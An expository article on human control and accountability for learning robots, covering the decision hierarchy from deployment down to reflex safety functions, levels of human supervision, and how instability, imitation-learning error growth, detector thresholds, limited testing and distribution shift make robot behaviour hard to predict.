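# Human control and accountability in the decision hierarchy of learning robots

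## Learning robots and the levels at which decisions are made

A learning robot gets at least some of its behaviour from data or experience rather than from rules written by programmers. Examples include a warehouse arm that picks unfamiliar objects out of a bin and a robot vacuum cleaner that recognises a charging cable and steers round it. Engineers choose the training data and the tests, but they do not specify what the robot will do in every situation, and they cannot always predict it. This raises the questions of which decisions about a robot should stay with people and who is accountable when it hurts somebody.

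In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) define a robot as a complex machine with sensors and motors that extends what people can do. They call a machine autonomous when people delegate tasks to it. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, describe four views of robots: as mere machines, as things with an ethical dimension, as moral agents without minds, and as a new species that will surpass people morally and intellectually. The first paper's definition is enough to raise the questions about control, because whenever people delegate a task to a machine, one can ask who delegated it and whether they can take it back.

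Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, trace the debate back at least to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote about the ethics of automatic machines in 1950 and 1964. The subject got the name "roboethics", which Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, credits to the engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, at a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in early 2004. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who later wrote about ethical controls for armed robots, told Robohub that his interest dated from that meeting. In 2005 EURON, the European Robotics Research Network, funded a project to draw up a roadmap of ethical issues over the coming decade, and from 2005 to 2008 the European Union project ETHICBOTS studied how people would live with robots, software agents and bionic devices. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*,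 described the problem in the form it still has. They argued that homes and offices vary so much that robots working there would probably have to learn general rules of behaviour from experience, and that makers might then be unable to say in the user manual exactly what the robot would do.

### How a robot learns

An imagined home-assistance robot has a wheeled base, an arm, a tray and a pair of cameras. It carries hot drinks from the kitchen to an eighty-year-old woman who can no longer manage a full mug safely. Its software includes a person detector, a program that marks where people appear in each camera image. The robot slows down or stops when the detector marks someone near its path, but if the detector misses someone, the robot may drive into them while carrying a hot drink.

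Engineers would almost certainly build the detector by supervised learning, which means learning from examples labelled with the right answer. They collect many images and pay people to draw a box round every person in them. They then feed the images to a neural network, in effect a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network produces its own boxes for each image. A training program measures how far these are from the human-drawn boxes, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Afterwards the engineers try the network on a test set of labelled images that they kept out of the training. Marino and Tamburrini explain that a good score on the test set is evidence that the network will also do well on future images. This assumes that the collected images are representative of future ones.

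A robot with a detector still needs a policy to move. The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Engineers often write it as π(a | o), the probability of taking action *a* given observation *o*.

One way to get a policy is reinforcement learning. The robot, or more often a simulated copy that cannot break anything, tries out actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The training program adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each *r* is a reward and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to choose the rewards. For the hot-drink robot, they might be 10 points for delivering a mug, minus 5 for a spill and minus 1,000 for touching a person. Whoever chooses these numbers also decides how heavily to weigh a bruise against cold or late tea.

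Imitation learning avoids the scoring, so nobody has to decide how heavily to penalise a spill. A person guides the arm through the task, by hand or with remote controls, perhaps hundreds of times, while the robot records its camera images and the arm's movements. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers use these recordings as labelled examples for ordinary supervised learning. However, the policy picks up the demonstrators' habits, good and bad, and the recordings contain nothing about situations the demonstrators never encountered.

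Vision-language-action models combine several of these ingredients. Google DeepMind brought the term into use in 2023 with its RT-2 model. Developers start with a network already trained on enormous amounts of text and images from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations. The resulting model takes a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language ("take the tea to the armchair") and puts out motor commands. RT-2 coded each movement as a short string of numbers, which the network generated much as a chatbot generates words. Some of the web training carries over, so a robot may respond sensibly to the word "armchair" even if no demonstrator ever steered it to one.

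It also matters when the learning stops. Makers commonly freeze the weights before sale. They choose one version of the policy, test it and install it in every unit, and it does not change with use. A robot that keeps learning after sale changes its weights in the customer's home, from its own failures or the customer's corrections. After a year, two robots of the same model may behave differently in the same hallway. Neither is then quite the machine the maker tested. Some makers periodically send out new weights over the internet, which replaces one frozen policy with another, possibly overnight and without the owner noticing. A robot with frozen weights can also store maps and preferences, which change its behaviour without changing its network. The hot-drink robot, for example, might keep a note that its owner likes her tea on the low table.

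### Learning robots in factories and homes

Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs arranged roughly like a person's, moved from demonstrations into commercial work in the mid-2020s, mostly at narrow jobs. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had spent about eleven months in BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. By the same month, Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes in a warehouse in Georgia. A humanoid that does one of these jobs all day is used more like an industrial arm than like a domestic helper.

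Homes are harder because nobody arranges them to suit robots. The learning robots that households own in large numbers are vacuum cleaners, some of which use trained detectors to avoid cables and pet mess. More general machines are at an earlier stage. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots with arms tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses where they had not been trained, though the robots did not always succeed. In October 2025 1X, another company, began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores beyond NEO's own software, the customer could book a session in which a 1X employee guided the robot's movements remotely, possibly from another city.

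### Operational autonomy

Advertisers and critics both call such machines autonomous, which causes confusion because philosophers and lawyers already use the word for people. Amoroso and Tamburrini separate two meanings. Personal autonomy belongs only to self-aware beings who are conscious of the world around them and can act on genuine intentions of their own. They find it interesting to speculate about whether any machine will ever have it, but think the question has no bearing on the ethical and legal problems of existing systems. Operational autonomy is only the ability to carry out a given task, once started, without further human intervention, so even a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off has it.

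Operational autonomy is always relative to a task. The hot-drink robot may be autonomous in crossing the living room but not in deciding whether anyone wants tea. The term also covers systems with very different stakes, from a thermostat to a robot that performs part of an operation. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a drone that navigates by itself has aroused far less concern than a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The laws of war regulate the choice of target, responsibility for the attack depends on it, and it involves moral choices about other people's lives. Judging how much a robot's autonomy matters therefore requires knowing which decisions its software makes.

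### The decision hierarchy

Some decisions about a robot are made once, in an office, while others are made hundreds of times a second inside the machine. The decision hierarchy orders these decisions, from whether and why to use the robot down to its single movements, with a person or a program in charge at each level. Control engineers have long built software in layers, with commands passing down and sensor readings passing up. The decision hierarchy extends this structure upwards to include the people who bought the robot and gave it its instructions. Writers on robot ethics have come close to this idea. Capurro reproduces the topic list of a 2011 workshop on roboethics in Shanghai, which includes "Position of humans in the control hierarchy" under the heading of psychology. Datteri and Tamburrini (2009), in *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics*, divide the problems of care robots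 by what is at stake for people: their physical and mental integrity, their autonomy, responsibility, and fair access to medical resources.

The highest level is deployment, which covers whether to use a robot at all, for what purpose and where. People make this decision, and usually several are involved. The maker decides to sell a robot for carrying hot drinks, lawmakers set the conditions of sale, and the eighty-year-old woman, her daughter or a care service decides to bring one into the flat. They may take months to decide and then not reconsider for years.

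Goals and permissions are the next level down. They specify what the robot is to achieve and what it may do on the way, such as whether it may enter the bedroom, carry an open mug or only a cup with a lid, or move while a grandchild is visiting. The owner or a carer normally sets these within limits that the maker has built in, and the owner also gives the individual order for a cup of tea.

The task plan breaks the order into steps: drive to the kitchen, grasp the mug, set it on the tray, choose a route, cross the room, put the mug down. In a factory, an engineer may write the plan in advance and leave it unchanged for months. In a home, a program usually writes the plan when the order comes in, and a person sees it only if the designers chose to display it.

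The motion policy turns each step into wheel speeds and joint movements, many times a second. It is usually a learned program, and it takes input from the person detector. The decisions come too fast for a person to approve each one. A remote operator of the kind that 1X offers can take over this level completely, but is then driving the robot instead of checking how the program drives it.

The lowest level consists of reflex safety functions, such as a bumper that cuts power on contact, a cap on the arm's force and an emergency stop button. Engineers tend to keep learning out of this level and use fixed code or plain wiring, which they can test more thoroughly. The reflexes react within a fraction of a second and override the motion policy.

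Decisions low in this ordering cover little and happen fast, but they can override higher ones or have serious consequences. The emergency stop is at the bottom, and it overrides everything above it for as long as someone holds it down. The person detector is also at a low level. For each shape in the image, it produces a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the shape is a person, and the robot reacts only above some threshold. If the maker sets the threshold at 0.3, the robot will stop for coats on hooks and often deliver the tea cold. At 0.8, it will make fewer pointless stops but miss more people. The engineer who picked the threshold, perhaps in an afternoon and perhaps two years before the sale, also decided how much risk of a scald the household would run. The woman who owns the robot has probably never heard of the threshold. She is formally in charge of goals and permissions,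 but the engineer made a choice several levels down that she might well regard as hers.

Newer designs can also merge the levels. A vision-language-action model that goes straight from "take the tea to the armchair" to motor commands may never produce a separate plan, which would leave no list of steps for a person to read and reject. Designers can instead keep the levels separate. In July 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported on a surgical robot with two learned layers, one that issued short instructions in plain English and one that turned each instruction into movement. The robot carried out the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs outside the body. Because the layers communicated in English, a person could correct the robot by speaking to it.

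### Levels of control, and the loop

A person and a program can share control of any one decision in the hierarchy. In 2016, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, set out a five-level scale for sharing control of the decision to attack a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt his scale with changes to levels 4 and 5. The scale also fits a robot's choice of route when it carries a hot drink across a living room.

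| Level | Weapon, as in Amoroso and Tamburrini | Hot-drink robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts any attack | The owner steers the robot with a joystick |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | A tablet shows three routes and the owner picks one |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack | The robot picks a route and waits for the owner to press "go" |
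| 4 | A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override or abort | The robot picks a route and sets off, while the owner watches with a stop button |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on goals that people set at the planning or activation stage | The robot brings tea at four every day under the settings from its first week, with nobody watching |

The most important step is from level 3 to level 4, where the robot no longer waits for a person to act but goes ahead unless a person stops it. If the owner has dozed off, a robot at level 3 or below brings no tea, while one at level 4 or above brings it anyway. A person is commonly said to be "in the loop" when the system waits for them (levels 1 to 3), "on the loop" when they supervise and can intervene (level 4), and "out of the loop" when the system runs without them (level 5).

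The shorthand works for one decision at a time, but people often apply it to whole machines, where it gives them very little information. The owner of the hot-drink robot is in the loop for ordering the tea, since the robot brings none until she asks. She is on the loop for the drive across the room, provided that she is watching. She is out of the loop when the detector judges that a shape by the sofa is a cushion and not a child. A maker who advertises "a human in the loop" for this robot could therefore be referring only to the tea order.

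Surgery has its own scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini take from a 2017 proposal by Yang and co-authors. At level 0 the robot only follows commands, as the da Vinci system typically does in keyhole surgery. At level 1 it constrains or corrects the surgeon's movements. At level 2 it carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen and supervises, and at level 3 it works out strategies under supervision. At level 4 it performs a whole procedure under supervision, and at level 5 it does so unsupervised. Sharkey's scale varies only the human's part in a fixed decision, while the surgical scale also varies how much of the decision hierarchy the robot takes on, from a single movement to an entire operation.

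Robots at the same level of autonomy can need different degrees of human supervision. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare two surgical robots at level 2. ROBODOC mills bone to a plan made before the operation. Because bone is rigid, the robot can measure it accurately and the scene changes predictably. STAR, an experimental robot that has sutured pig intestine, works on soft tissue that shifts with breathing and blood flow. Its supervisor must repeatedly judge whether the robot is adapting properly, which is arguably the more demanding job. Similarly, a hot-drink robot is arguably harder to supervise at a birthday party than in an empty corridor.

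At level 1 of the surgical scale, some robots keep the instrument out of regions that the surgeon should not enter, so a program sometimes corrects a human hand. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that the surgeon must be able to override the correction. The surgeon is then both below the program in the decision hierarchy, because it can correct the surgeon's movements, and above it, because the surgeon can override it. It is harder to say whether the owner of the hot-drink robot should have a similar power when the robot stops. If it has stopped for a coat on a hook, she can see the mistake from her chair and send it on, but if it has detected a child behind the sofa, she may not see the child and may send it on anyway.

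## Instability and uncertainty in robot behaviour

In a 2008 report, the ETHICBOTS researchers described two common difficulties with mobile robots. A robot may take a noticeably different path when it reruns the same program from the same starting mark, even if the experimenter matches the conditions as carefully as possible. This is an example of instability, the tendency of small differences in starting conditions, surroundings or training to grow into large differences in behaviour. The robot's sensors also give it only partial and noisy data about the room. This is a source of uncertainty, which means that the robot or its makers have incomplete knowledge of the surroundings or of how the robot will behave in them.

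Instability and uncertainty can occur separately. A simulated robot may fall in a different direction if its starting angle changes slightly, but an engineer who knows the exact angle can rerun the simulation and get the same fall, so the robot is unstable without its behaviour being uncertain. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the wall and returns to it after every bump is stable, but its maker does not know whether the buyer has a glass door that the sensors cannot detect. In a real home the two problems usually occur together, because nobody can measure a robot's position perfectly and instability magnifies any measurement error. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such unpredictability can leave nobody responsible for the harm a learning machine does, so it matters how unpredictable these machines really are.

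### Small differences at the start

Suppose that a robot makes the same trip twice, from two starting positions a small distance d₀ apart. If the system is unstable, the gap between the two paths after t seconds is roughly

d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast nearby paths separate. If a carer parks the hot-drink robot 1 mm to the left of yesterday's spot and λ is 0.5 per second, the gap grows about 148-fold in 10 seconds, to roughly 15 cm. That could put the robot on the other side of a chair leg. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks and the starting error does not matter. The formula holds only while the gap is small, since two paths in the same living room can never be further apart than the walls allow.

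More careful parking helps only a little. If a carer places the robot to within 0.1 mm, ten times more accurately, the 15 cm gap appears only 4.6 seconds later (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 0.5). Another tenfold improvement would add another 4.6 seconds.

In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, Nehmzow and Walker (2003) measured the Lyapunov exponent, λ, of a small wheeled robot, a Pioneer II, driving around a square arena. An overhead camera logged its position four times a second. λ was about 0.1 per second during 54 minutes of wall following, and about 0.3 per second during 109 minutes in which the robot crossed the arena and turned away from obstacles. If differences in position grew exponentially at these rates throughout, a 1 mm difference would reach 10 cm after 46 seconds of wall following, but after only 15 seconds of obstacle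 avoidance. Differences grow more slowly during wall following because the robot keeps returning to the same line along the wall.

Nehmzow and Walker then put an obstacle in the arena, first in the centre and later off-centre, and λ stayed at about 0.3. They found this encouraging because users can choose a robot's program but often cannot choose the room. However, they tested only one robot in one small arena, and wrote that the results needed consolidation. A living room with a dog in it might well affect λ more than the cylinder they used as an obstacle.

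Learned policies can be highly sensitive to small changes in a robot's state. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained controllers with three standard reinforcement-learning methods on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged figure walk. When they changed the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, the original and altered runs had clearly separated after 50 steps. The simulator had no noise, so slipping feet or bad sensors cannot explain the separation. All three methods produced chaos on the standing, walking and running tasks, meaning that nearby paths separated exponentially but stayed within a bounded region. With no controller acting, nearby paths did not separate exponentially, so the instability came from the trained controllers. On the simplest tasks, two of the three methods produced controllers that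 brought nearby runs back together.

A chaotic robot can still do its job well. In the pole-balancing task, one controller scored well even though its exact movements were unpredictable, because they stayed within a range where every position earned a high reward. Likewise, the hot-drink robot could deliver the tea every day even if nobody could predict which side of the armchair it would pass. This unpredictability is a nuisance only if something is in the way on one side, such as the owner's feet.

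### How errors compound in imitation learning

A robot that learned to drive by imitation makes small mistakes, and each mistake affects what it sees next. Suppose a robot carrying a hot drink drifts a little too close to the sofa. The recordings it was trained on contain no example of how to get back from there, so its policy has to extrapolate, and its next action may take it even further from the training data.

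When a robot learns a policy by imitating demonstrators, its mistakes can change what it observes later and lead to further mistakes. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell derived a limit on the resulting cost in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in the situations that the demonstrators encountered, and let T be the number of decisions in the task. If each decision has a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. If mistakes did not affect later observations, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε.

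*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of why a robot's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, T. If the robot has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is completely lost from then on, it gets all the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. Multiplying these and summing over t gives an expected number of mistakes that grows with T²ε as long as mistakes are rare.

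A robot whose policy makes ten decisions a second makes 100 during a ten-second crossing. If the policy errs once in a thousand decisions and the errors are independent, the robot takes 0.1 wrong actions on average. If it never recovers from its first error, so that every later action is also wrong, the average is about 4.9. For a 20-second crossing, that average rises to about 18.8, nearly four times as many. A test on short trips would therefore make this robot look much more reliable than it is on longer ones.

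This is a worst case, though errors do grow quadratically in some problems. A robot that can recover from a mistake within a few steps does much better. Ross and colleagues proposed a training method, DAgger, in which the demonstrator supplies the right action in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Under suitable conditions, errors then grow only in proportion to T.

The quadratic bound applies to choices from a list, such as left, right or straight on. Robots mostly choose continuous quantities, such as wheel speed, for which errors can grow faster. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in use can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die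 away by themselves, and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent.

The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has a demonstrator whose actions stabilise it but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either demonstrator. A learner that imitates well must act in a way that makes its small errors compound in one of the two systems. In a simulation of a system designed to be hard in this way, sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy.

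The theorem covers policies that are smooth and either deterministic or random in a very simple way. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two techniques already popular in robotics can avoid its bound. In action chunking, the policy carries out a short sequence of movements, four or eight in their simulation, before it uses new observations. Diffusion policies generate movements by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, even with plain behaviour cloning. If the physical system is unstable, however, there are cases that no method can handle from demonstrations alone. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this result as the reason to change how robots act and how people collect data, since a better learning procedure would not be enough. Such a bound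 does not predict how often any particular robot will fail, but it explains why a low error rate on recorded demonstrations is weak evidence about a long task.

### Training again and training further

Small differences in training can also cause large differences in behaviour. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and put it in a basket, with two red balls as distractors. Cowling repeated the training with different random seeds (numbers that determine, for example, the order in which the program sees the examples) and ran 1,340 scored trials on the real arm.

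Cowling compared training runs with different random seeds for four kinds of robot policy. Four runs of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the same 200 demonstrations produced policies that succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 trials. These policies differed mainly in how often the arm moved at all, as it never started in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of the trials, respectively. Two versions of Diffusion Policy were trained on the same 100 demonstrations, and one succeeded 6 times while the other never did. For the remaining two kinds of policy, Cowling could not detect a difference between seeds beyond what chance would produce.

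The failure to start probably came from the demonstrations. The human operator had typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving the arm, and the recordings included this pause. Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay in the starting position, and it failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the idle seconds from the recordings and retrained it, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. An operator would probably not realise that pausing before each demonstration could teach the robot to stay still.

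The choice of which weights to adjust had an even larger effect. Cowling adapted π0.5, a large pretrained model from Physical Intelligence, to the task in two ways, using the same demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 4 of 110 trials when training adjusted 0.07% of the weights, and in 130 of 200 when it adjusted 16.7%. Raising the learning rate tenfold also somewhat improved one of the failed versions, which suggests that the first method had trained the model too little. Somebody who had tried only that method would have concluded that the model did not work on this arm.

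A robot can also keep learning after it has a working policy. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot arm that had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor belt. Before further training, it succeeded in 24 of 25 trials under familiar conditions but only 8 of 25 under unfamiliar ones, such as when the carrot was near the limit of its reach. After two more rounds of training, it succeeded in all 25 familiar trials and 17 of the 25 unfamiliar ones. It had improved by learning to stretch further and pick the carrot up by its leaves. A carer who had learned to keep clear of the arm's old movements would have to learn the new ones.

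Further training can also make a robot worse. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a policy on many tasks, then trained copies of it further on single tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this usually helped. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, however, the further-trained copy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, well below the original policy, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its initial pose. Oddly, this failure disappeared when the researchers changed the conditions. A test result therefore applies to one set of weights, and neither more training nor better average performance guarantees that a new set will keep every ability of the old one.

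### What learning from examples can guarantee

Computer scientists have tried to calculate how much uncertainty remains after a program has learned from examples. Leslie Valiant introduced the best-known framework in 1984. Its name is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Imagine that the person detector chooses one rule from a finite set H of candidate rules, and that the chosen rule gets every training example right. The rule is approximately correct if it errs on at most a fraction ε of future examples. The word "probably" allows for an unlucky training sample, with probability at most δ. Both conditions hold if the number of training examples, m, satisfies

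m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules in the set.

We call a rule bad if it errs more than a fraction ε of the time. The probability that a bad rule gets all m independent training examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them does so is at most |H|·exp(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

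Suppose the detector has 2²⁰ candidate rules, about a million, and its maker wants at most 1% errors with 95% confidence. Then ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05, and about 1,686 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules would require only 69 more. For a realistic neural network, though, the bound is not much use. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so the bound comes to about 2.2 billion examples. That many would be enough, but engineers often get good results with far fewer.

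Marino and Tamburrini used PAC learning to argue that makers may be unable to certify their robots, but one of their supporting claims needs correcting. Citing a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant, they wrote that two-term DNF, a class of simple rules, is not PAC-learnable. A two-term DNF rule joins two lists of conditions with an "or", for example "(warm and moving) or (upright and has a face)". Pitt and Valiant's result applies only if the learner must give its answer as a two-term DNF rule, and it assumes that RP ≠ NP, roughly that fast algorithms that use random numbers cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

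A program can learn these rules efficiently if it may express them in another form. The example is logically the same as "(warm or upright) and (warm or has a face) and (moving or upright) and (moving or has a face)". The program can start with every possible pair joined by "or" and cross out each pair that some positive example violates. The remaining pairs, joined by "and", make up a rule that works. The hard part is finding a rule with exactly two terms that fits the examples, not getting enough examples. For 20 yes-or-no features, about 4,700 examples are enough, by the formula above.

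Marino and Tamburrini's wider argument still holds after the correction, because the guarantee leaves out two things that matter more for robots. Like a good score on a test set, it applies only if future examples come from the same source as the training examples. If the maker photographed people standing in well-lit offices, a 1% error rate on such photographs implies nothing about a woman lying on a dark carpet after a fall. A difference between the conditions in which a robot was trained and tested and those in which it is used is called a distribution shift. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, point out more generally that all successful learning depends on background hypotheses about the world. Because these hypotheses are conjectures, any prediction that depends on them is also a conjecture.

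The PAC guarantee also limits how often errors occur but, as Marino and Tamburrini note, does not ensure that the rare errors will not be particularly disastrous. A detector with a 1% error rate has the same ε whether it mistakes coats for people or people for coats.

### Missed people and false alarms

The person detector can miss a person (a false negative) or mistake an object, such as a coat or a lamp, for a person (a false positive). The maker can adjust the detector's threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other.

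Suppose that engineers try three thresholds on 1,000 images with a person near the robot's path and 1,000 without, and that in the home a person is near the path in 2% of the detector's checks. The last three columns of the table give the total harm from 1,000 checks in the home, measured in pointless stops, for three opinions on how bad it is to miss a person. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | People missed, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 1,000 | Cost if a miss is as bad as 20 stops | 50 stops | 1,000 stops |
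|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 206 | 396 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 99 | 859 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 10 | 70 | 160 | 3,010 |

Each threshold is best under one of the three opinions, and engineers cannot determine by measurement which opinion is right. The overall error rate does not help them choose and can be badly misleading. In this home, the detector is wrong in about 20% of checks with the threshold at 0.3 and in 1.3% at 0.8, the most accurate setting, but it misses 15 times as many people at 0.8.

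A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the trade-off by plotting, for every possible threshold, the share of people detected against the share of empty scenes that cause a false alarm. Here the curve passes through 99% detected with 20% false alarms, 96% with 6%, and 85% with 1%. Changing the threshold moves the robot along the curve, but only a better detector or an easier room moves the curve closer to the ideal of 100% detected with no false alarms.

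Even a full ROC curve doesn't fully describe the risk. It depends on the test images, so a distribution shift can change it without anyone noticing. It is also based on individual images, whereas the robot sees a stream of them. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 4% of people would miss the same person twice in a row only 0.16% of the time. But a child in a dark jumper on a dark sofa is about as hard to see in the second image as in the first. Stopping can also be risky, because sudden braking can spill an open mug the robot is carrying.

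### What tests can establish

A maker could avoid this theory by running the robot many times and counting the failures. Suppose the hot-drink robot completes 300 independent trips without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the maker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no trials fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one trial fails, the maker needs about 473 trials to support the same claim.

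A 1% failure rate is not very reassuring, because a robot that brings tea four times a day would fail about once every 25 days. To show that it fails less than once in 100,000 trips, the maker would need about 300,000 trips without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take nearly three years of continuous driving. A fleet of robots could finish sooner if they all ran the same software. Strictly speaking, the maker would have to restart the count whenever it changed the weights.

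The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred trips through one test kitchen are good evidence about that kitchen but much weaker evidence about 300 customers' kitchens, because a reflective oven door that confuses the robot in one home will probably confuse it on every trip there.

Most robotics experiments have far fewer trials per policy. To measure how much this matters, Cowling tested twelve trained policies twice each on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The outcome changed between success and failure in 40 of 120 cases, although the operator had tried to put the balls back in the same places. If every trial had been an independent draw at the policy's average success rate, about 44 would have changed. A single success was therefore weak evidence that the robot had mastered that arrangement. Two policies tested ten times each had to differ by about six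 successes before Cowling could rule out chance.

*RoboDojo* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale, having tested three policies in three separate rounds on 18 real tasks. Results on several individual tasks varied more than the overall scores, especially on tasks with a lot of physical contact or many stages. The likely causes are small differences in object position, surface contact and sensor readings, with errors accumulating during the task. An average over many tasks can therefore be fairly steady even when results vary on the one task a customer cares about.

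Simulation removes some sources of variation, such as misplaced objects, but not all of them. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published results on simulated household tasks with the same trained weights and seeds. On three tasks, the scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The researchers suspect that the simulator drew lighting, shadows or objects slightly differently each time. Identical software can also produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) recommends against making identical runs the sole test of whether a result holds up on another machine. An investigator who replays an accident should likewise expect that the robot may not behave exactly as it did the first time.

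### Robot policies under changed conditions

Several research groups have recently measured how distribution shift affects robot policies. The TRI LBM Team ran one of the more careful studies on real robots. It trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and evaluated them in 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The testers did not know which policy they were testing, ran the policies in random order, and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places.

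Success rates fell on most tasks when the researchers changed the conditions. They had made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, so the absolute rates indicate little about robots in general. Policies pretrained on many tasks were clearly better than single-task policies on 3 of 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones. Broad training made the policies more robust but did not remove the effect of the changed conditions.

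Simulation allows many more trials. In October 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* introduced a test that takes the tasks in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top exercises, and varies seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes cut the success rate of some vision-language-action models from 95% to below 30%.

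Newer models do considerably better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 standard trials (96.75%) and in 8,027 of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus trials (80.03%), without extra training for the changed conditions. Its success rate stayed high when the lighting (94.92%) or background (94.05%) changed, but was much lower with a different camera viewpoint (65.67%) or starting pose (60.77%).

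*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same weak points in six models, which averaged 58.26% under camera changes and 60.35% under changes to the robot. A tilted camera may cause more trouble than a darker room because it changes where a mug appears to be, rather than just how it looks, so the movement that used to reach it now misses. The model that scored best under normal conditions dropped to 73.91% under changed ones, while a model that had ranked below several others scored highest, at 85.31%. Buyers who choose a robot by its standard score may therefore not get the most robust one.

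Larger changes in conditions can make a robot fail much more often. In simulations described in *Retrieve to Act* (2026), the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model dropped from 82% to 11% as the offset in the robot's starting pose grew from 0.1 to 0.5 radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven models and found that, on average, they kept less than half of their normal success rate when their commands reached the robot late. The success rate of one of the seven, AVA-VLA, fell from 95.00% to 49.67% across all the changes in the test.

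A robot can also score well under changed conditions because it ignores what was changed. LIBERO-Plus found that rewording the instruction hardly affected the models, and further experiments showed that they tended to ignore the instruction altogether. They could apparently guess the task from the scene. A hot-drink robot that ignored instructions in this way would pass a test with ten polite ways of asking for tea at the armchair, but might still drive to the armchair when its owner asked for the tea in the kitchen.

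*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) gives more detail than such averages because it paired every changed trial with an unchanged one. Each condition had 80 pairs of long household tasks, and the robot succeeded in 59 of the 80 unchanged trials.

| Change | Successes that became failures | Failures that became successes | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, mildest level | 7 | 6 | 58 |
| Camera angle, middle level | 21 | 6 | 44 |
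| Camera angle, strongest level | 18 | 7 | 48 |
| Robot's starting position, strongest level | 24 | 3 | 38 |
| Image blur, strongest level | 59 | 0 | 0 |

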